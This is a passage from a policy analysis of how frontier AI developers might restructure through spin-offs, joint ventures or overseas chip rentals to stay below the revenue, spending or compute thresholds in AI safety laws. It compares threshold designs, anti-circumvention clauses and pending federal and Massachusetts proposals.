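So far, these deals have moved researchers into companies that are already far above the safety laws' revenue line. They would matter more to those laws if the startup had first trained a frontier model. The buyer could then license the finished model and employ the people who made it, without having trained it, much as P could by buying a model's weights. A test based only on votes would also not count Meta's non-voting 49 percent stake in Scale AI. The Federal Reserve's rules address this by presuming control when an investor holds a third or more of a company's total equity.

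### Export rules based on ownership

American suppliers need a licence to send controlled technology to companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List. For years, a subsidiary of a listed company counted as a separate buyer unless it was listed too. The department listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023 but didn't add six of its subsidiaries until two years later.

On September 29, 2025, the department introduced the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. The rule combines the stakes of listed owners, so two with 25 percent each are enough. The department said this closed a loophole. China objected, and after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the department suspended the rule for a year from November 10, 2025.

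The rule had been in force for six weeks, too short a time to show how companies would respond. The department suspended it through November 9, 2026, so the rule was due to return the next day unless the department extended the suspension. Whether it did so is unconfirmed.

In an older case, Huawei, which was on the US Entity List, sold its Honor phone brand in November 2020 to a group of dealers and a state-backed company in Shenzhen, and kept no shares. Huawei said publicly that the sale was meant to save a business that could no longer get essential parts. Honor soon resumed buying American chips. Losing access to suppliers is, however, a far stronger reason to sell a business outright than compliance costs of $5 million a year.

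Chinese companies can also keep full ownership and buy AI services through a subsidiary in another country. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of companies with likely military ties, but the list mainly restricts government purchasing. Alibaba and Tencent have real businesses in Southeast Asia, so having a subsidiary in Singapore doesn't prove that they meant to avoid restrictions. The motive is clearer in the spyware industry, where the Atlantic Council found that vendors repeatedly set up foreign subsidiaries specifically to bypass export controls.

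In September 2025, Anthropic added its own aggregation rule to its terms, barring any company that is more than 50 percent owned by entities in China or another unsupported country, wherever the company operates. A private supplier can adopt such a rule quickly, but it knows only what customers tell it about their owners.

TikTok is the best-documented case of a technology company restructuring to stay under an ownership limit. A 2024 law banned the app in the United States if a Chinese owner held 20 percent or more. Its Chinese parent, ByteDance, is also a leading AI developer. In January 2026, ByteDance moved the American app's data and content operations into a joint venture and kept a 19.9 percent stake. Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX took 15 percent each. ByteDance kept the advertising and shopping businesses and licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture.

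The parties made the deal to comply with the law, so there is no need to infer their motive. The result still matches the economic model's prediction that owners will keep stakes just below the level that counts as control. It also resembles structure (b), in which P keeps 15 percent of the new company and a licence. Congress had anticipated that a limit on the percentage owned would not be enough, so the law also prohibits continued cooperation on the algorithm. The president decides whether a sale meets these conditions, and Trump had approved the plan in September 2025.

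### Chinese labs and overseas data centers

In 2025, export controls restricted where advanced chips could go but mostly didn't stop Chinese companies from renting them abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers, and that this had increased after the United States tightened restrictions on chip sales to China that April. The data centers belonged to non-Chinese operators, so no ownership test would have covered them.

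The Wall Street Journal described a more elaborate arrangement, in which four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases of hard drives, trained models on rented servers and took the results home. Their company had first rented servers through a Singapore subsidiary, then registered a Malaysian one when the data center's operator became worried about scrutiny.

The newspaper also traced about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips to a data center in Jakarta that served INF Tech, a Shanghai startup. Aivres, an American company about a third owned by Inspur, sold the servers. The Affiliates Rule would not have covered Aivres, because it applies only to foreign companies and starts at 50 percent ownership.

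The timing and the suitcases suggest that the most likely motive was access to restricted chips. The companies could also have had innocent reasons to rent abroad, such as serving local customers, getting cheaper electricity or complying with laws on where they may store data. Renting was generally legal, so most of these companies were using a gap the government had left open. In June 2025, an American official made a more serious allegation, telling Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to obtain chips.

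A lab that can't buy the chips it needs has far more reason to look for another structure than a developer near the $500 million line does. If the lab rented chips through a company it didn't formally own, the data center's operator would have to find out whose model was running on its machines. An attorney general would have to do much the same if P paid for the computers and the contract was in S's name.

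## Which threshold designs resist avoidance

Legislators who want to keep frontier developers inside a safety law can choose what to measure, how to count related companies and what to require on each side of the threshold. A threshold that is hard to escape may also cover companies whose models endanger nobody. Four tests help to compare the options:

- how cheaply a company can change the measure without changing its AI work
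- whether the law adds up related companies
- how large the jump in duties is at the threshold
- how many harmless firms the law covers

A law is also harder to avoid if it covers developers that pass either of two thresholds, because a company then has to get below both. California, New York and Illinois place a developer in the upper tier only if it passes both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, so a company can leave that tier by getting below either one. For most developers, revenue is the easier one to get below.

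### Revenue, counted with affiliates

Revenue figures come from a company's accounts and are hard to falsify, but a developer can shift the timing of sales or rewrite its contracts.

The main weakness is that a company can train a model without earning revenue, by using investors' money or, in P's case, by paying a separate company that it doesn't control. All the heavier duties begin at once, so the jump is large. The design covers few harmless firms, because a company with large sales stays outside the law until it starts a frontier training run.

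### Spending on AI

Spending is more closely tied to training a model than sales are. A company can give up a sale and still train the same model, but it can't train the model without chips and engineers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample definition covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Including plans removes the delay in the states' revenue test, since a company founded in January with a $2 billion budget is covered from its first day. They also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the companies at the frontier and their budgets change more slowly than the models do.

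A developer could understate its research spending by classifying engineers who improve a model as product staff, or by treating chips that both train models and serve customers as a cost of sales. Depreciation can also keep the reported figure low. If a company buys $3 billion of chips that last five years, it spends the cash this year, but its accounts may show only $600 million a year, which never reaches the threshold. The federal tax credit for research gives American companies a reason to report more research spending, so tax filings could provide a partial check, but they don't show AI research separately.

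The sample wording applies to "an individual or entity" and leaves the courts to decide how to treat splitting, so a law using this test would need its own aggregation rule. The threshold is also high for a company that trains only one model, since the compute for P's run costs about $167 million.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act set its threshold at $100 million and counted only computing costs, which left less room to avoid it by reclassifying staff. California's SB 1047 used a similar figure. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains that SB 1047 required developers to calculate the cost at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Under that rule, a company couldn't bring a startup below the threshold by renting it chips at half price.

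A test based on computing costs becomes weaker as prices fall. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million buys 1.8 x 10^26 operations. If the price fell below $1.20, P's entire run would cost less than $100 million, and the model would no longer be covered by the law despite being just as capable.

### Training compute alone

A legislature could drop the financial test and give every developer above 10^26 operations the full set of duties. Corporate structure would then hardly matter, because a model needs the same amount of computing whoever owns the company that trains it. Several companies could still share a training run to stay under the threshold, so the law would need to add up their computing.

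Bullock and colleagues consider training compute easy to measure and hard to manipulate, and note that a developer can estimate it before training starts. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more skeptical. They ask whether the total should include the computing used to produce artificial training data, failed runs that restart from an earlier point, or learning that continues after release. If a developer uses 9 x 10^25 operations for the main run and 2 x 10^25 to generate its training data, the model exceeds a threshold of 10^26 only if data generation counts, and two states could decide that differently.

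Total training compute is fairly clear for one long run on existing text, but it becomes harder to define as developers use more synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A law could settle most questions about what counts toward the total in a page of definitions, though they would need frequent revision.

A deeper problem is that a model below the threshold can be very capable. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024, which outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. To cover such models, the May 2024 version of SB 1047 also included any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Later amendments replaced this test with the $100 million cost condition, which narrowed the bill.

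A developer can escape a threshold based on performance tests by not finding out what its model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law triggered by dangerous properties would give companies a reason not to look for them.

A law with only one tier also creates a larger jump in duties at the threshold. A run just above 10^26 operations costs about $56 million in computing, so $5 million in yearly compliance costs would add about 9 percent. A startup could avoid the compliance costs by stopping at 9.9 x 10^25 operations. The number of harmless firms a compute threshold covers changes over time. A threshold of 10^26 operations now covers the developers of a handful of models, but as more models pass it, some will be well behind the frontier.

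### Either-or tests

Anthropic's 2025 proposal would cover a company that meets either of two cutoffs, $100 million in revenue or $1 billion in spending. A lab that spends heavily would be covered even if it had no sales, as would a company with large sales that does its research cheaply.

The disadvantage is that the law has to define and check two financial measures. It will also cover more companies, including some that pass one threshold for reasons unrelated to danger. A compute threshold limits that problem, because a company that trains only small models is not covered, however much it earns or spends.

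Anthropic (2026) changed the figures in its Advanced AI Framework, a June proposal for federal rules. The rules would cover a developer only if it trained models with more than 10^25 operations and either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

Changing the threshold from total revenue to revenue from AI would exempt a company like P. P earns $20 billion from other products, so it could train a frontier model itself and stay uncovered until its AI sales or research budget became large. A company that sells a model together with office software would also have to decide how much of the price is for the AI, and a developer near the threshold would have a reason to choose a low figure.

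### The four structures under each design

The table applies five threshold designs to the invented group. In each case, training the model takes 3 x 10^26 operations. The company that trains it spends $300 million a year on AI, including $167 million on computing for this run, and nobody else in the group does AI research. P pays $200 million a year for the model in structures (b) and (d). In (c), the partners fund the venture by buying shares, so it has no revenue of its own. Both revenue tests count affiliates. "Covered" means that the company that trains the model owes the heaviest duties.

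| Structure | Revenue over $500 million | AI research spending over $1 billion | Computing cost over $100 million | Training compute over 10^26 | Revenue over $100 million or research spending over $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Wholly owned subsidiary | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| (b) Spin-off, P keeps 15 percent and a licence | Depends on the licence | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
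| (c) Joint venture, P owns half | Depends on the partners' agreement | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Depends on the partners' agreement |
| (d) Unrelated startup S | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

The $500 million revenue test is current law, so the other columns show what would change. With a test of $1 billion in research spending, the subsidiary leaves the upper tier, because P's $20 billion in sales no longer counts and the group spends only $300 million on AI. The spin-off and the joint venture also fall below the threshold, whatever their contracts say. If the developer spent $1.2 billion a year, this test would cover all four structures. The test therefore works well for companies at the leading edge but poorly for a company that trains a single model slightly behind them.

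The computing-cost test changes the result for the spin-off, the joint venture and S. Each spends $167 million on the run, so each is covered regardless of who controls it. The compute test gives the same result, since all four models are at three times the compute threshold. The two tests differ for a smaller run. Training a model with 1.5 x 10^26 operations exceeds the compute threshold but costs about $83 million, which is below the cost threshold. Neither test covers the subsidiaries if four of them divide the run equally and the law counts each one separately.

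Under the either-or test, the spin-off is covered because P's licence fee alone exceeds $100 million, and S is covered because the fee raises its revenue from $60 million to $260 million. Coverage begins the following January, when the payments count as the previous year's revenue. The lower revenue threshold accounts for both changes. Whether the joint venture is covered still depends on control, because it has no revenue and spends less than $1 billion. With the thresholds in Anthropic's 2026 framework, none of the four structures would be covered at this level of spending.

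New York's discarded test, based on computing costs, therefore resists these structures best, provided that the law counts related companies' spending together and adjusts the dollar threshold as computing gets cheaper. Legislatures turned to revenue because a spending test would also cover startups, but a company that can pay for $100 million of computing can probably afford a safety framework.

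None of the five designs places the duties on P itself. In every covered cell, they fall on the company that trained the model.

### A defined control test and a look-back

If a legislature keeps the revenue test, the easiest improvement is to define control. The definition in Ball's draft statute would cover the joint venture in both revenue columns, but whether it covered the spin-off would still depend on the licence.

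A presumption based on business dealings, like the Federal Reserve's, would go further. If the law presumed that a customer providing more than half of a developer's revenue controls that developer, P would count as an affiliate of S, since it pays $200 million of S's $260 million in revenue. S could try to rebut the presumption by showing that it makes its own decisions. But an independent startup with one large early customer would have to make the same argument.

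The presumption of control should probably cover purchases of models but not the supply of chips. Many small labs rent all of their computing from one cloud company. If that counted as control, the cloud company's revenue would put nearly all of them in the upper tier.

Timing rules can prevent a company from quickly getting below a threshold by restructuring. Suppose a state counted the revenue of current affiliates and of any company that had been an affiliate in the preceding three calendar years. After a spin-off in December 2027, P's revenue would count until the end of 2030, when the model would probably be out of date.

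A three-year lookback is harder to avoid if exceeding the threshold in any one of those years is enough to cover a company. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, instead requires turnover of at least 7.5 billion euros in each of the last three financial years. One low year is therefore enough to fail the turnover test, though a company can also qualify by market value. Requiring all three years protects companies that have only recently grown large, but it does little to stop a company from deliberately keeping its turnover below the threshold for a year.

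A long look-back is hard on a spin-off that really has become independent. The law could let such a company apply for early release, as section 117 of the Dodd-Frank Act does for former bank holding companies.

### Duties that follow the model

A look-back doesn't help if P buys the finished weights from a company it never controlled. New York's first RAISE Act made the buyer responsible, but only if the seller kept no rights. A stronger rule would treat a company as the developer if it acquires a frontier model's weights under an exclusive licence or pays for most of the training. P would then count as a large frontier developer in the spin-off case, and in structure (d) if it had funded the training.

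Extending this to everyone who downloads an open-weight model is harder to justify. A hospital group with $600 million in revenue that runs a public model on its own computers would count as a large frontier developer, although its use adds little to the danger because anyone else can download the same file. Covering S through its computing costs makes more sense than pursuing its users, because only S can assess the risks before release.

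Companies that modify a model fall between these cases. The European Commission's one-third rule covers fewer harmless firms than Ball's draft, which sets no minimum amount of computing. But a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, so a law could also cover smaller modifications when a company distributes the result to the public.

### Ownership disclosure and designation by a regulator

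New York and Illinois require ownership statements only from companies that already consider themselves large. They could instead require a one-page statement from every frontier developer, listing its owners, affiliates, combined revenue and largest customers. Few companies would have to file while only a handful of models have been trained with more than 10^26 operations. A state can't get this information from the federal database of company owners, because in March 2025 the Treasury Department exempted American companies from reporting to it.

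The statement would not change who is covered, but a company that omitted affiliates from it could be liable for the omission.

A law could also let a regulator designate developers that the numerical test misses, as the European Commission can do for models under the EU AI Act. A state could limit this power to developers above the compute threshold. Its regulator could then move a spin-off or a well-funded lab into the upper tier without extending the law to companies that train small models.

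Designation is hard to plan around because no percentage or dollar figure guarantees that a company will avoid it. That also makes it unpredictable for honest companies. Designations can be challenged too, and the council that designated MetLife lost in court. Bullock and colleagues point out that agencies can update a definition faster than a legislature can, but that their rules face legal challenges that a statute doesn't. Federal challenges have become stronger since 2024, when the Supreme Court told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

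### Graduated duties

Bunching studies suggest that sudden jumps in duties lead firms to stay small or report false figures, so legislatures often consider phasing duties in as firms grow. Suppose a state replaced a $5 million jump in compliance costs at $500 million in revenue with three steps: $1 million at $250 million, another $2 million at $500 million and another $2 million at $1 billion. At a 20 percent margin, a developer near the middle step would forgo at most $10 million in sales to stay below it, compared with $25 million under the single threshold.

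This works less well against restructuring. If P moves its AI work into a separate company with little revenue, that company falls below all three steps and still saves the full $5 million.

Giving the lower tier more duties would address both problems. If every frontier developer had to publish a safety framework and a summary of its risk assessments, a company would save less by leaving the upper tier, and the public would lose less information. Rinehart's highest estimate of first-year compliance costs under an earlier version of the RAISE Act, about $560,000, is about 1 percent of the computing cost of the smallest frontier training run. The audit could stay in the upper tier because it is probably the most burdensome duty for a small company.

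### Anti-circumvention clauses

The most direct response is a clause that lets a court or regulator ignore a structure that a company adopted to avoid the law. California's legislature passed one in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. It told courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and make affiliated companies jointly liable, to the maximum extent the law allows, if two conditions were met:

- In designing their corporate structure, the affiliated companies took steps to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability".
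- As a result, the structure would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or a court order to stop a violation.

The clause dealt with who pays after a violation, so it would have helped the state collect from P if P had put the training in a subsidiary with no assets. It would not have changed which developers the law covered. SB 1047 had little need for a rule that did, because its main test was the amount and cost of the computing used for the model. The clause applied only to affiliated companies, so it would not have reached a spin-off that P no longer controlled.

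It is unconfirmed whether the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a similar clause. That version did have the rule on transferred models, which required no proof of motive. The amended act has neither the clause nor the rule.

Under Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act, a company that provides platform services may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split those services" by contractual, commercial, technical or any other means to get around the act's numerical thresholds. The European Commission can still designate a company that does this as a gatekeeper, the act's term for a platform with the heaviest duties. If the Commission suspects such a practice, it can demand any information it considers necessary. The act already counts a whole corporate group as one undertaking, so Article 13 supplements an aggregation rule.

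A similar clause for AI would clearly cover four subsidiaries that divide one training run, since nobody would train a model that way for any other reason. It would be less useful against the spin-off, because Article 13 applies to splits made "in order to circumvent" the thresholds, and P could say its real purpose was to attract outside capital or create a focused management team. To prove otherwise, a regulator would need emails or board papers that mention the safety law.

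American merger law has the same limit. Under federal notification rules, regulators must disregard any device meant to avoid a filing and look at the substance of the transaction, but this has not stopped large AI companies from licensing startups' technology and hiring their staff.

A legislature could strengthen an anti-avoidance clause by shifting the burden of proof. For example, it could presume avoidance if a developer separates from a large company less than a year before a frontier training run and then supplies the model mainly to that company. The developer would have to show that it would have made the same deal without the law. An honest spin-off should be able to show this from its own planning documents, at some legal expense.

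Even a strong anti-avoidance clause works best as a supplement to a computing-cost test. To enforce the clause, a regulator has to discover the spin-off and win a case about its purpose, whereas the test covers the spin-off automatically.

### The federal proposals

Congress may replace the state thresholds before anyone tests them. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It developed from their discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which the legal research group LawAI describes as the product of months of negotiation.

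According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, it has three tiers:

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports and incident reports |
| Large | $50 million in revenue plus $1 billion in AI development spending over a rolling 36 months | Also a safety framework, a yearly independent audit and registration |
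| Very large | $5 billion in revenue plus $10 billion in spending | Also ongoing assessment by a licensed outside organization |

The commentary estimates that the top tier covers about five companies. It also describes the bill as a welcome fix to the discussion draft, which based its threshold only on revenue and would have let a well-funded lab with no sales train frontier models without any duties.

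The rolling 36-month period makes it hard for a developer to avoid the threshold by moving spending from December to January. But if "plus" means that a developer must exceed both figures, a lab that spends $5 billion and sells nothing stays in the lowest tier. The spin-off would also stay there, because at $300 million a year its 36-month total never exceeds $900 million. Both companies would be covered if exceeding either figure were enough.

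Anthropic has circulated a competing draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that both bills would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act. Hashim also criticizes Anthropic's draft as rigid because it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If companies found a way around a federal law that no agency could adjust, only Congress could fix the law. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, wrote a new rule to close the gap that Barclays and Deutsche Bank had used.

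David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected to the compute threshold of 10^25 operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* puts that threshold at about a hundredth of the 10^27 operations associated with leading models. Sacks wrote that the draft "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He repeated the objection on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation.

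Sacks is right about the compute threshold alone. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^25 operations cost about $5.6 million, which many startups can afford. But Anthropic's June framework also requires $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, and few startups have either. Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026) lists five companies that currently qualify: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

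The draft bill probably keeps that financial condition, though this is unconfirmed. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Even with the condition, some younger companies could qualify. Cursor, a startup in Sacks's sense though not a small one, may well meet both parts of the test. Its own training for its Composer 2 model took roughly 1.8 x 10^25 operations, based on the share its employee gave, and in November 2025 it announced that its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion.

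The lower compute threshold is also harder to escape by training slightly less, an advantage that Sacks's objection leaves out. A developer that stops at 9 x 10^25 operations avoids the state acts entirely but would still be at nine times Anthropic's threshold. Combining a low compute threshold with an either-or financial test keeps this advantage while exempting most small companies.

The bill's text is likely to change. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic called the part that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and will rewrite it. Anthropic is not known to have agreed to change the compute threshold.

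### The Massachusetts proposal

Massachusetts may add heavier duties in the meantime. Its Senate passed a provision in July 2026 that would require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that big developers would have to hire evaluators for this testing every four months, and that Anthropic disagrees with other large technology companies about the proposal. Ryan (2026) reports in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that OpenAI has warned the proposal would cause confusion.

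Frequent evaluations would give companies more reason to avoid the threshold. Three evaluations a year at $1 million each would add $3 million to the $5 million annual cost in the earlier example. At a 20 percent margin, the range of revenue in which a company gains by staying below the threshold would widen from $25 million to $40 million. The separation that barely paid for P at a cost of $5 million would also become more attractive.

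The provision's chances are uncertain. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals up to June 2026 had won little support, while more modest ones that followed industry practice became law. The Senate attached its provision to an economic development bill, and the House version, which passed 148 to 2, doesn't mention frontier AI. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that negotiators from the two chambers have had the bill since July 30 and were still in talks on December 3. The bill will expire with the session unless both chambers agree on a final text and pass it by January 5, 2027.
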